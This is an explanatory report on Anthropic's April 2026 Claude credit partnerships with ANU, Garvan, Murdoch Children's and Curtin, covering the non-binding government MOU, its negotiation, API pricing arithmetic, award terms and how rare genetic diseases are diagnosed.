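# Anthropic's AUD 3 million Claude research partnerships with Australian institutions

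## What was announced in April 2026 and who took part

On 1 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that it would give four Australian research institutions AUD 3 million worth of access to its model, Claude. The four are the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, the Garvan Institute of Medical Research in Sydney, Murdoch Children's Research Institute in Melbourne and Curtin University in Perth. Together they planned six projects. Four concern the genetics or treatment of disease, one brings Claude into university programming courses, and one supports researchers in many fields through a data science institute.

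On the same day, Anthropic and the Australian government signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU) on AI, a statement of intent without legal effect. Anthropic (2026) announced the MOU and the research partnerships in one post, *Australian government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety and research*, and some press reports treated them as a single agreement.

### The signing and its dates

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder and chief executive, came to Canberra for the occasion. According to emails and briefing papers that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released under freedom of information law, he was to meet Prime Minister Anthony Albanese at Parliament House from 9:30 to 9:50 am. Tim Ayres, the Minister for Industry and Innovation and Minister for Science, was to attend with Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. Ayres signed the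 *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) for the government, and Amodei signed it for the company.

Later that morning Anthropic hosted its own event at Parliament House, the Futures Forum, where Amodei spoke on stage, according to Capital Brief's *Anthropic signs MoU with federal government to collaborate on AI*. Most staff of ANU's School of Computing attended, and Zac Hatfield-Dodds, an ANU graduate on Anthropic's technical staff, gave a talk on AI agents, according to the school's *ANU Partners with AI Safety Company Anthropic*.

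Anthropic's post is dated 31 March because the company works on San Francisco time. Canberra was 18 hours ahead that week, so 9:30 am on Wednesday at Parliament House was 3:30 pm on Tuesday at Anthropic's headquarters. The time difference presumably also explains why a later page on the company's website, *How the Garvan Institute is changing the way it does science*, places the Garvan announcement, part of the same event, in "March 2026".

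The announcement date took some negotiation. In February an adviser to Charlton wrote to Anthropic that an announcement at that month's AI summit in India looked unlikely, and suggested either 2 March or a date that fitted Amodei's visit. A later submission to Ayres, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources released alongside its brief *Meeting with Mr Dario Amodei* (2026), set out plans for a signing on 30 March and an announcement on 1 April. In a separate note to the department's secretary, its most senior official, staff said they expected Ayres to sign at the meeting with Amodei. The published MOU is dated 1 April.

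The visit was also part of a commercial expansion. Anthropic had said in March that it would open a Sydney office and that its executives would visit at the end of the month to formalise partnerships. The office officially opened in the last week of April, when the company also named a general manager for Australia and New Zealand (Anthropic, 2026).

### Claude, credits and agents

Former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. They included Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president. Anthropic develops Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Further training turns them into assistants that can answer questions, summarise documents and write software.

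API credits are a prepaid balance for using Claude through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. A laboratory that wants to ask the same question about thousands of DNA differences will automate the requests this way. Anthropic charges by the number of tokens in the input and output, and a token is roughly a short word or part of a longer one. A university cannot use the credits to pay a scientist or buy a DNA sequencing machine, and Anthropic does not let researchers spend them in the Claude web app.

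Several of the Australian projects depend on agents, in which software lets the model choose a step, carry it out with a tool such as a database search, read the result and choose the next step, until the task is complete. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes code, runs it and corrects the errors. Because of these repeated steps, an agent can use far more tokens than Claude would use to answer a single question.

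The credits come through AI for Science, a programme that Anthropic began in May 2025 to give free API credits to researchers at academic and non-profit institutions. At the launch, Anthropic said it would choose researchers by their contributions to science, the potential impact of the proposed work and how much AI could speed it up, with a particular focus on biology. The Australian awards are broader in scope, covering programming courses as well as research, and Curtin's share extends to law and the humanities. When Anthropic widened the programme in August 2026, it said its support until then had gone largely to the biological sciences.

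### Genomes, genes and variants

Understanding four of the six projects requires some genetics. A person's genome is their complete DNA, a sequence of about three billion letters of four kinds. Around 20,000 stretches of that sequence, called genes, contain the instructions for making proteins, the molecules that carry out most of a cell's functions. Much of the remaining DNA has no known function, but some of it controls when and in which cells a gene is active.

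Sequencing means reading the letters of a person's DNA. Software then compares them with a standard reference sequence, and each difference is a genetic variant. Everyone has millions of variants, and nearly all are harmless. Diseases such as cystic fibrosis and muscular dystrophy are caused by one or two variants. People have two copies of most genes, and some diseases appear when one copy is faulty, while others appear only when both are.

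Diagnosis therefore means finding one or two variants among millions. Daniel MacArthur, who works on this problem at Garvan and Murdoch Children's, told Anthropic that sequencing is now straightforward and that interpretation causes the delay. A small group of experts must gather evidence on each suspicious variant from databases, clinical registries and published papers. This work, called variant curation, can take many hours per variant. He said that genetic disorders together affect about one in 17 Australians, and that more than half of affected families still get no clear answer.

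In common diseases, by contrast, many variants each add a little to a person's risk, and most of them lie outside the genes. Nearly all cells in a body share the same genome, but a heart muscle cell and an immune cell use different parts of it, so a variant may do damage in only one type of cell. If researchers learn which cell type and gene are involved, they have a candidate drug target, a molecule (usually a protein) for a treatment to act on. They can test a possible target in heart muscle grown in a dish from stem cells, which can develop into other types of cell.

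### The recipients and their projects

| Recipient | Unit or partner | Named lead | Task for Claude | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU | John Curtin School of Medical Research | Dan Andrews | Analyse sequencing data and help build diagnostic software | Diagnose rare disease without depending on individual specialists |
| ANU | School of Computing | Alex Potanin | Serve as a tool in coursework | Prepare students to develop software with agents |
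| Garvan | With UNSW (University of New South Wales) | Joseph Powell | Help link genetic variants to disease in specific cell types | Identify new treatments |
| Garvan | Centre for Population Genomics | Daniel MacArthur | Automate parts of variant analysis | Diagnose children with rare genetic conditions faster |
| Murdoch Children's | Stem cell medicine programme | None named by Anthropic | Help identify drug targets | Treat childhood heart disease |
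| Curtin | Curtin Institute for Data Science | None named by Anthropic | Assist research projects across the university | Expand the institute's work with academics |

ANU seems to have been furthest along in April, since Anthropic's announcement used the present tense for the university's medical team and the future tense for the work at Garvan, Murdoch Children's and Curtin. ANU (2026) described Andrews's group as building tools that encode decades of specialist knowledge, and he said Claude Code made this fast enough that the group had begun to "think much bigger". Students in TechLauncher, a team project course in the School of Computing, were already using Claude and Claude Code. Potanin planned to extend the credits to a large first-year course and several others from the second semester of 2026.

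Garvan has two genetics projects. Powell's group holds genomic data on individual cells from tens of thousands of people and wants to learn how genetic variants cause disease in particular cell types. MacArthur's project starts with an individual undiagnosed child, and he described teams of agents that would each search one kind of evidence around the clock and alert human curators to anything relevant.

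Anthropic's descriptions of MacArthur's project have become more modest. In April, Anthropic wrote that the project would "automate the complex genetic analysis" that delays diagnosis. By July, in a call for applications from other rare disease researchers, Anthropic (2026) described a system that drafts variant classifications for experts to review. The later description fits MacArthur's earlier statement that the aim was not to replace expert labour.

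Much less is public about the other two recipients. Murdoch Children's Research Institute already has a partnership with the Gladstone Institute, an American biomedical research centre, that uses stem cell medicine and computational biology to find therapies for childhood heart disease. Heart transplants, the current last resort, depend on scarce donor organs and require children to take immune-suppressing drugs for life. Anthropic has not said whether its credits support that partnership or other work in the stem cell programme. For Curtin, it listed six broad fields, from health sciences to engineering, but no individual projects.

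### Overlaps between the institutions

Murdoch Children's receives credits for its own heart disease work and also runs the Centre for Population Genomics jointly with Garvan. Anthropic listed the Centre's project under Garvan's name. MacArthur holds positions at both institutes. His team is also working with the Victorian Clinical Genetics Service, which is not a recipient.

UNSW is not one either, although it is Garvan's partner in the cell-type project. The link appears to be Powell, a Garvan professor whom the UNSW Cellular Genomics Futures Institute lists as its director.

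The name Curtin can also cause confusion. The John Curtin School of Medical Research belongs to ANU and has no part in Curtin University's award; both institutions are named after the same wartime prime minister. ANU's School of Computing wrongly called ANU the "only university" among the four, although Curtin is also a university. ANU's central press office correctly called ANU "one of four research institutions".

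### Credits outside the AUD 3 million

On Monday 30 March, two days before the signing, Anthropic announced a scheme for Australian start-ups. Venture-backed companies working on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling or medical diagnostics can each receive up to USD 50,000 (about AUD 72,000) in API credits. Tarre (2026), in *Australia, Anthropic sign AI safety & research deal*, reported the scheme as separate from the research grants. Readers could easily mistake it for part of the AUD 3 million because Anthropic described both in the same post.

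Anthropic has since used the same figure in two offers separate from the April awards. Its July call for rare disease projects offered up to $50,000 in credits to each successful applicant, and in August the wider AI for Science programme set the same limit for each project.

### Where the information comes from

Most of what is known about the partnerships comes from Anthropic and its partners. Anthropic's announcement has the fullest list of recipients and aims, and it is the main source on Murdoch Children's and Curtin, though it gives each only one sentence. ANU's two releases add names, courses and the amount for the university, AUD 500,000. They also repeat some of Anthropic's sentences almost word for word, so they don't independently confirm those points.

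The Garvan interview is the most detailed account of the scientific plans, but Anthropic published it as a customer story, on a page that invites readers to contact its sales staff. In it, Powell describes a "dramatic speed-up" between a genetic signal and a potential therapy but gives no before-and-after timings. His remarks and MacArthur's are good evidence of what the two scientists intend and how they regard the tool, but weak evidence of how much faster or more accurate the work has become.

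Government papers, which come from a party with different interests, are the best source for the dates but contain little about the credits. The readable parts of the ministers' brief cover investment, data centres, copyright and AI safety, and mention that Anthropic had no role in any government grant. Officials redacted a good deal of other material. In one release, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) disclosed the title of a document on the "engagement architecture" of the MOU but withheld all of its contents, so the files do not show whether officials discussed the research partnerships in private.

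Press coverage mostly restates the announcements, with occasional errors. Mediaweek's *Anthropic and Albanese shake hands on $555bn deal* valued the agreement at AUD 555 billion, although the MOU specifies no sum.

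## How the partnerships relate to the government agreement

The Commonwealth of Australia and Anthropic are the only parties to the MOU. The text does not include the names of the four research institutions or the AUD 3 million figure. Anthropic arranged the research partnerships directly with the institutions and announced them on the same day as the MOU. The projects match some of the MOU's aims, but none addresses its aims on AI safety.

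### The National AI Plan and the text of the MOU

The MOU grew out of the National AI Plan, which the Australian government released on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. In it, the government announced the AI Safety Institute and committed to seeking collaborative arrangements with leading AI and technology companies. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes such arrangements as "high-level" and "non-legally-binding", and says the one with Anthropic is the first.

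The text that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources published is only about 600 words long. Its official subject is "collaboration on AI opportunities", and after an opening section on shared values it deals with safety, the economy, supply chains and the domestic technology sector. Three clauses bear on research institutions:

- Under clause 2.2, Anthropic will "explore opportunities" to expand in Australia and to collaborate with research and academic institutions, "including on AI safety research".
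- Clause 5.1 covers support for start-ups, research, education and skills. The possible partners listed there are the National AI Centre, which advises businesses on adopting AI, and the Future Skills Organisation, a training body.
- In clause 5.2, Anthropic "intends to take steps towards ensuring benefits" for local industry and researchers "through access to its infrastructure".

Anthropic could have funded six other projects, or none yet, and still have acted consistently with the wording of all three clauses.

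### Which clauses the projects fit

| Clause | Subject | Funded projects that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Technical exchanges with the AI Safety Institute and similar bodies | None |
| 2.2, general part | Collaboration with research and academic institutions | The five research projects |
| 2.2, final words | AI safety research | None |
| 5.1 | Support for start-ups, research, education and skills | All six |
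| 5.2 | Researchers' access to Anthropic's infrastructure | The five research projects, if Claude counts as infrastructure |
| 5.3 | AI in the public service | None |

The partnerships best match clause 5.1 of the government agreement. The programming courses at ANU come under education, and the other five projects come under research. Anthropic's separate credits for start-ups also fit this clause.

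Clause 5.2 depends on the meaning of "infrastructure", which the parties did not define. If the word includes Claude, API credits directly give researchers access to infrastructure. But other clauses concern data centres and the infrastructure AI will need in the region, so the word may refer to computing facilities in Australia, which the credits do not provide.

Clause 3.1 mentions healthcare as part of the parties' plan to examine AI's effects on productivity and society using the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use Claude. The medical projects instead aim to diagnose and treat disease, and nobody has described them as part of that economic work.

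### Research with Claude and research on AI safety

AI safety research studies AI systems themselves, and Australian researchers were doing it before the MOU. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes an international exercise that tested how well AI models follow safety rules in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) describes another, which looked for better ways to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The Australian experts in the language exercise came from the national science agency CSIRO, UNSW's AI Institute and three smaller organisations, and none came from the four institutions that now receive credits.

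Researchers in the funded projects, by contrast, use Claude to study something else, such as a patient's DNA or a heart cell. Students in the programming courses use it to learn and to build software. ANU's headline about partnering with an "AI safety company" describes the donor, but a reader could easily think it describes the work too.

There is some overlap between the two kinds of research. A genetics team that wants to rely on Claude has to test how often it is wrong, but such a test usually covers only whether the tool suits one task. It would come closer to safety research if the team also studied a general question, such as how an error spreads when several agents depend on each other's work. Australia's AI Safety Institute lists the behaviour of AI systems in "multi-agent environments" among its research interests, and MacArthur plans to use teams of agents at Garvan. A joint study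 would therefore be possible, but Anthropic has not announced one.

### What "no legal effect" means for the credits

The MOU has no legal effect, so it gives the researchers no legal right to their credits. If Anthropic stopped supporting a project early, the institution would have to rely on whatever terms it had agreed with the company, and the government could not use the MOU to intervene.

The MOU also gives Anthropic no preferential treatment in Commonwealth procurement, grant programs or regulatory decisions. This matters because Anthropic is making gifts to research institutions while seeking government business. Under clause 5.3, the parties will explore uses of its models in the public service. However, a rival supplier could not enforce the provision on preferential treatment, because the MOU has no legal effect. The supplier would have to rely on the ordinary rules on procurement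 and grants for protection.

Neither side has to enter into any further arrangement, and the government remains free to deal with other companies. The parties, Anthropic and the government, may also make "separate arrangements to support specific areas of collaboration". The research partnerships do not appear to be such arrangements, because there is no sign that the government is a party to the research awards.

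In a brief for ministers, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote that the MOU would "operate like a 'head agreement'", meaning a general agreement under which more specific ones can follow. It gave AI safety and the use of AI in the public service as examples, and expected government departments to do the negotiating. Anthropic also had no role in any government grant, so the credits appear to be a private contribution from the company rather than part of a jointly funded government scheme.

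### The negotiation, August 2025 to April 2026

The earliest meeting listed in the brief was on 11 August 2025, when Charlton met Anthropic in the United States. Emails released by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources show that an adviser to Ayres was discussing an MOU with the company by mid-November. On 1 December the adviser sent Anthropic an advance copy of the National AI Plan, under embargo until the next morning.

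The government was also in talks with other AI companies. On 3 February 2026 an official asked other departments for any objections to the final drafts of "MOUs with leading AI companies", according to papers from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (2026). She gave them two days and said some recent edits brought the text into line with a letter of authority from the Prime Minister. The recipients whose addresses are legible include officials in Treasury, Finance, Home Affairs and the employment department, but nobody from a health or education department. Other addresses are blacked out. That there were several drafts may help explain why the wording on research is so general.

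Anthropic proposed changes to the MOU, and on 6 February Charlton's adviser told the company that the government had accepted them "with only two minor exceptions" and was considering an additional clause, 5.3, on the public service. Five days later she wrote that the text had in-principle support across the government. Charlton and Amodei met on 18 February at the AI summit in India, where they discussed the MOU and Anthropic's investment plans.

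As far as the legible papers show, the March negotiations were largely about data centres. The government was about to publish its expectations of companies that build them, and on 11 March a senior official asked Anthropic to discuss how the MOU could recognise these expectations. The two sides met the next day. On 13 March the official sent Anthropic an updated MOU and a confidentiality deed, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026). The released papers do not show what the deed covered or whether anyone signed it. The government published its expectations on 23 March, and in clause 3.3 of the MOU Anthropic undertakes to align its Australian operations with them.

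Officials do not mention the AUD 3 million in the legible text of these papers. They may have had no part in the awards, but the papers are too heavily redacted to be sure. A submission in which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked Ayres to approve the MOU is almost entirely blacked out after its first page. Several of the exemptions officials relied on protect business information and material given in confidence, and either category could include a company's plans for research gifts.

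One passage can be partly checked because the Prime Minister's department released its own copy of the ministers' brief with slightly different redactions. That copy shows a line that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources withheld from its own releases. The line concerns Anthropic's interest in building data centres in Australia, not research. Many other lines are redacted in every copy.

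### How each side presented the link

Anthropic drew the closest link between the MOU and the credits. It called the agreement an MOU "for AI safety and research", and in his statement on the signing Amodei mentioned the work on disease diagnosis immediately after Australia's investment in AI safety. The company wrote that its credits for researchers and start-ups would "directly contribute" to the goals of the National AI Plan. This claim concerns shared aims, since the research credits come from AI for Science, which began before the MOU.

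Anthropic's post also states its safety commitments more firmly than the MOU does. In the post, the company committed to sharing findings on its models' capabilities and risks and to taking part in joint safety and security evaluations. Clause 2.1 of the MOU provides only for "technical exchanges and collaborations" and does not mention joint evaluations.

In *New agreement on AI collaboration with Anthropic*, ministers Ayres and Charlton (2026) opened by welcoming AI investment on terms that suit Australia, and Ayres said the MOU signalled that the country was "open for business". They noted Anthropic's intention to support local researchers but mentioned neither the AUD 3 million nor the four institutions. Because ministers usually like to announce money for children's medical research, this omission is weak evidence that the awards were the company's own initiative.

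ANU presented its partnership as part of AI for Science. In another version of the announcement, from ANU's computing staff, Potanin called the university's share a "donation", which is consistent with a voluntary gift from a company.

Some journalists conflated the two announcements. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic the first AI giant to join Australian National AI Plan* (2026) correctly described the MOU as non-binding, but reported that it included a plan for Anthropic to work with Australian health researchers. The published text contains no such plan.

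The Nightly's headline, "Anthropic seals new multi-billion dollar deal with Albanese government", is harder to defend because Anthropic made no spending commitment in the MOU. Anthropic's post said only that it was "exploring investments" in data centres and energy. The research credits are worth AUD 3 million, which is 0.3% of AUD 1 billion.

### Criticism of the MOU

Several critics objected that the MOU was too weak. Kate Chaney (2026), the independent MP for Curtin in Perth, welcomed it as a sign of long-overdue leadership on AI but said it fell short of what Australia needed. She said the government had been "hands-off" and that the National AI Plan did little to capture AI's opportunities or manage its risks. An Australian Financial Review opinion piece, *Experts Warn Australia Against Settling for Handshakes in AI Data Centre Negotiations* (2026), argued that AI companies' demand for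 Australian land and electricity gives the government bargaining power, which it should use to obtain enforceable commitments.

The Greens were more concerned about secrecy and about who would be harmed. In *Government must not sell out Australian artists and environment* (Australian Greens, 2026), Senator Sarah Hanson-Young said Australians had a right to know the details of the agreement, and warned of harm to creative workers and of the energy and water that data centres use. The government published the full MOU on the day it was signed, which answers part of her complaint, but the rest still holds because of the confidentiality deed and the blacked-out papers.

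The objection about enforceability is fairly weak for the research credits, because they are a modest gift and each institution can settle its own terms with Anthropic. It is more serious for the safety clauses, because the government needs information about new models that only their developer can supply.

### Safety cooperation since April

The AI Safety Institute, the government's main body for this work, is part of the same department that signed the MOU. It tests AI models, helps regulators respond to risks and takes part in international work on AI safety. The institute was still new during the negotiation, and in February Charlton's adviser proposed meetings with Anthropic about its role and how it would engage with the company.

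The released papers also contain an undated agenda for a one-hour technical discussion between the government and Anthropic. It listed the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it adds safeguards as its models become more capable, and Constitutional AI, its method of training models on written principles. Officials also planned to ask about testing for misuse and how Anthropic would report a possible threat to public safety. One 15-minute item is blacked out. The legible items involve exchanging information, which is a reasonable first step, but no joint research.

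By June 2026 the institute listed collaboration "under memorandums of understanding with frontier AI labs" among its activities, but it did not name a project with Anthropic. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a safety study with an Australian university since April. Some work may be happening privately, since developers and governments often keep the details of safety tests confidential. The institute's joint research with its British counterpart has a clearer basis. According to a summary by the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, an agreement between the two countries specifically includes research on how to measure, test and manage AI risks.

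The most concrete development so far came in June, when Anthropic gave the Australian government access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from public release because it can find weaknesses in software. Before that, the company had reportedly briefed government agencies without letting them use the model, according to Information Age's *Anthropic gives Mythos AI to Australia's cyber defenders*. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, welcomed the change. About 150 organisations in 15 countries gained access in the same expansion, according to a summary on MP Kate Chaney's website, *Australia gains access to powerful AI amid questions about readiness* (2026), so the MOU was probably not the deciding factor. The access also lets defenders find flaws in their own systems, which is different from studying the model's safety.

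Events in Britain suggest that the Australian institute may not be able to count on future access. Anthropic said in April that its arrangement with Australia mirrored those it had with safety institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan. It said early access under those arrangements had helped governments form an independent view of AI. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The MOU gives the Australian institute no stronger claim to access than the British one has, so Anthropic can decide with each new model whether to let it run tests.

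## What AUD 3 million in credits buys and on what terms

At Anthropic's current list prices, AUD 3 million in credits would pay for Claude to read about four million research papers. A typical researcher at OpenAI, where staff use AI very heavily, would use up the same sum in less than four years. How much the Australian projects can do with the credits depends on which model each project uses and how much text its agents process.

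### How Anthropic prices the API

Anthropic sets separate prices per million tokens for input, the text users send to Claude, and output, the text Claude writes. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Output costs five times as much as input on all the models below, partly because a model writes output one token at a time but can process input tokens together. The last two columns show how many tokens AUD 3 million would buy if researchers spent it all on input or all on output.

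| Model | Input, USD per million tokens | Output, USD per million tokens | All spent on input | All spent on output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 5 | 2,080 billion | 417 billion |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2 | 10 | 1,040 billion | 208 billion |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 20 | 521 billion | 104 billion |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 40 | 260 billion | 52 billion |

The prices in the first three rows come from Anthropic's *Pricing*. The price of Fable, the most powerful of the four, comes from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The previous version of Fable cost USD 10 and USD 50, and *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) dates the price cut to 9 November. Because credits are a balance in dollars, a price cut of a fifth lets the same award buy a quarter more tokens.

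A laboratory can often pay less than these prices. Anthropic charges half price for requests sent as a batch, which it processes later. Suppose a geneticist asks Opus 5.5 a standard question about each of 10,000 variants, sending 2,000 tokens and getting 300 back each time. The input costs USD 80 and the output USD 60, so a batch would cut the total from USD 140 to USD 70.

Anthropic also discounts repeated text, which matters most for agents. At each step, an agent's software normally resends everything the model has read so far, along with anything new. Anthropic can keep the earlier text in a temporary store called a cache. With Opus 5.5, storing text raises the price of the first reading from USD 4 to USD 5 per million tokens, but each later reading costs USD 0.20 per million. Users can combine this with the batch discount, although batches suit single questions better than agents, which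 need one answer before they can take the next step.

### From dollars to patients

At the exchange rate that Anthropic used in its April announcement, AUD 3 million is USD 2.08 million.

Four of the six projects are biomedical, so Opus 5.5 is the most suitable model for a worked example. Anthropic's Fable models block professional questions about biology and drug development because the answers could also help someone do harm, and in August the company wrote that biologists and chemists would be limited to Opus-class models for now. If an agent reads ten tokens for every one it writes, USD 2.08 million buys about 380 billion tokens on Opus 5.5 before any discounts.

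None of the institutions appears to have published how many tokens a patient's case requires, so this example uses invented but plausible numbers. Suppose that ordinary software has narrowed a patient's variants down to 20. For each variant, an agent takes ten steps, reading 20,000 new tokens at each step and writing 10,000 tokens in total. It would read 200,000 tokens of evidence per variant, or about one and a half papers, since Anthropic estimates that a typical research paper contains 125,000 tokens.

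| Work on one variant | Tokens | USD per million tokens | Cost in USD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and storing new evidence | 200,000 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Rereading stored evidence at later steps | 900,000 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Writing | 10,000 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1,110,000 | | 1.38 |

Twenty variants would cost USD 27.60, or about AUD 40 per patient. Without the cache, all 1.1 million input tokens would be billed at full price, and the case would cost USD 92. The AUD 3 million would cover about 75,000 patients at the lower price and 23,000 at the higher one. Failed runs, longer reading lists and extra agents to check the first one's work could easily multiply the cost. At ten times the lower price, the credits would still cover about 7,500 patients.

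Researchers who use agents all day can spend far more. OpenAI (2026) reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used USD 2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, AUD 3 million would cover about 870 researcher-days, or about seven months if each of the six projects had one such researcher. Most medical researchers would presumably spend less, because OpenAI's staff are developing AI systems and do not pay list prices for the company's models.

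### What the credits cost Anthropic and what they leave unpaid

AUD 3 million in credits costs Anthropic less than AUD 3 million in cash would. The list price has to cover the cost of running Claude and also contributes to research, salaries and profit. The difference is not public, but the company's discounts suggest it is considerable. In October, Anthropic offered American government bodies 40% off the API, according to its *Partnerships*. At that discount, the Australian researchers' usage would cost USD 1.25 million.

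Unused credits cost Anthropic almost nothing. The gift costs more when computing capacity is scarce, because the researchers then take up capacity that Anthropic could have sold.

Credits are also worth less to the institutions than cash, because the institutions still have to pay for staff, sequencing, laboratory work and the ordinary computers that process raw DNA data. If Claude suggests a drug target for childhood heart disease, someone at Murdoch Children's has to grow heart cells to test it in.

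Expert review may well be the largest of these costs in rare disease. If a specialist spent one hour checking Claude's work on each patient, 75,000 patients would take one person more than 40 years of full-time work. So the number of patients MacArthur's project can help probably depends more on money for salaries than on Claude credits.

### How the institutions share the money

ANU's AUD 500,000 is the only individual amount made public, and it is unclear whether it is cash or credits. Potanin called it a "donation", which could mean cash, and Woroni, ANU's student newspaper, reported it as a donation on top of free API credits.

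The donation is more likely to mean credits. In the same statement, ANU quoted Potanin as saying that a large first-year course would use "these credits", and he mentioned no other use for the donation. *DSI to lead initiative awarding $1M in Anthropic Claude AI credits*, an announcement from the University of Toronto's Data Sciences Institute, also uses the word "gift" for API credits.

The AUD 500,000 is probably part of the AUD 3 million, since Anthropic described the larger sum as credits for all four institutions. It is less clear whether it covers both of ANU's projects, because Potanin leads the computing one and was talking about students. Splitting AUD 3 million equally among the six projects would give each AUD 500,000, so ANU and Garvan would each receive AUD 1 million, and Murdoch Children's and Curtin AUD 500,000 each, but this is only a guess from the arithmetic. If ANU's two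 projects share AUD 500,000, the other three institutions have AUD 2.5 million between them.

AUD 500,000 could cover a lot of coursework. In Anthropic's example, a one-hour programming session with an agent costs USD 0.71. At that rate, ANU could buy about 490,000 hours, or 490 for each of 1,000 students. The example assumes light use, however, and a student who leaves Claude Code working on a large program could use many times as much.

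Anthropic has not said how much the other institutions receive, how long the credits last or how it selected the four. ANU seems to expect a fairly long arrangement, as Potanin said more courses would join "over the next couple of years".

### The rules of AI for Science

Anthropic does not appear to have published separate terms for the Australian awards, so the programme's general rules are the best available guide. Applicants need their research institution's consent, and residents of several countries, including China, Russia and Iran, cannot apply.

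According to Anthropic, its staff review applications on the first Monday of each month. They judge scientific merit and carry out a biosecurity review to check that the work could not enable harmful uses of biology. Successful applicants initially received up to USD 20,000 in credits for six months, but Anthropic has since raised the limit to USD 50,000 per project.

The Australian awards average about USD 350,000 per project, so Anthropic probably negotiated them individually instead of choosing them in a monthly review. Under the programme's procedure for large groups, members share one account and the group distributes the credits among them. This would suit an organisation such as Curtin's data science institute, which works with researchers across the university.

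Grantees can use only Anthropic's standard models and must follow the same usage policy as other customers. This could be a problem for AI safety researchers, some of whom deliberately try to make a model break its rules, because Anthropic gives them no exemption under the programme.

The official rules, in the version of 25 August 2026, allow Anthropic to cancel or change the programme, and grantees agree not to make any claim against it for doing so. For other disputes, Anthropic limits its liability to the value of the credits or USD 1,000, whichever is less, so a team with a AUD 500,000 award could recover at most USD 1,000.

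In return for the credits, grantees also agree to take part in surveys and interviews and to let Anthropic use their names and photographs in advertising without paying them. These rules date from almost five months after the Australian announcement, and the institutions may have negotiated better terms.

### Later awards

Anthropic has since made larger commitments in other countries. In Canada, it promised $10 million to eight institutions, according to the University of Toronto's *U of T Data Sciences Institute to lead initiative awarding $1M*. The university did not say whether these are US or Canadian dollars, but the total is more than three times the Australian one in either currency. The average per institution, $1.25 million, is also higher.

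Toronto's share is $1 million, and the university decides which of its researchers receive it. The Data Sciences Institute took applications from 20 July to 25 September 2026 and planned to have a scientific panel review them. Researchers with no connection to Anthropic could therefore compete for credits under a published procedure. In Australia, Anthropic announced most of the projects after they had been chosen. Curtin is the most likely exception, because its institute can use its credits in many fields and could run a similar competition.

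The July call for rare disease projects offered much smaller awards, each lasting six months. It had one track for scientists studying the causes of these diseases and another for young biotechnology companies developing treatments. Anthropic said results from the scientific track would be publicly available through the Monarch Initiative, an international rare disease consortium. It also invited researchers to test how well AI models handle rare disease tasks and to include "an honest accounting of where they fail". Anthropic has not announced a similar publication requirement for the Australian projects.

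In August, the company began offering scientists ordinary Claude subscriptions, which API credits do not cover. It opened 10,000 places worldwide for one year. Standard subscriptions are free, and larger ones cost USD 15 a month. The head of a laboratory at any academic or non-profit institution can register, so Australian groups outside the four recipients can also apply.

By late October, AI for Science had supported hundreds of projects in fields from medicine to mathematics. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) presented 20 partner organisations from around the world, a sign that the programme was moving beyond small awards to individual researchers. The Australian partnerships were an early step in that direction. Anthropic also promised USD 150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, an American government initiative to speed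 up science with AI. That is about 70 times the value of the Australian credits.

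## Finding the genetic cause of a rare disease

Daniel MacArthur's project at the Centre for Population Genomics and Dan Andrews's project at ANU both aim to speed up the diagnosis of rare genetic disease. For each patient, a laboratory reads the DNA, software reduces millions of variants to a shortlist, and specialists decide whether any variant on it explains the illness. MacArthur wants Claude to read the evidence on individual patients' variants, while Andrews's team uses it to write diagnostic software.

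### From a blood sample to a shortlist

The patient's doctor sends the laboratory a list of symptoms, preferably in standard terms that software can compare with known diseases. The laboratory extracts DNA from blood or saliva and cuts it into short pieces for a sequencing machine to read. Software then finds where each piece belongs in the reference sequence and lists where the patient's DNA differs from it.

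The laboratory misses some variants at this stage. The machine may read a stretch of DNA too few times to be reliable, which the laboratory can see from the software's count of reads covering each gene. Long repeats and large rearrangements are hard to detect from short pieces, and the laboratory may not learn that it missed one until it tries a method that reads longer pieces. Someone may also swap two samples. If the laboratory has sequenced the parents too, the swap is obvious because the child's DNA does not match theirs.

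The first filter is rarity. A genome contains 4.1 to 5.0 million variants, of which 40,000 to 250,000 are rare (Farris, 2026, *Clinical Variant Interpretation*, Mayo Clinic teaching slides). Software looks up each variant in gnomAD, a public database of DNA from about 807,000 people, and discards those too common to cause a rare disease. But gnomAD overrepresents people of European descent, so a harmless variant that is common in, say, a Pacific Islander community can look rare. This would show up as longer shortlists and more uncertain results for patients from that community.

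The rarity filter can also discard the variant that causes the disease. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015) warns that population databases contain some disease-causing variants. If the threshold was too strict, rerunning the filter with a looser one would bring the variant back.

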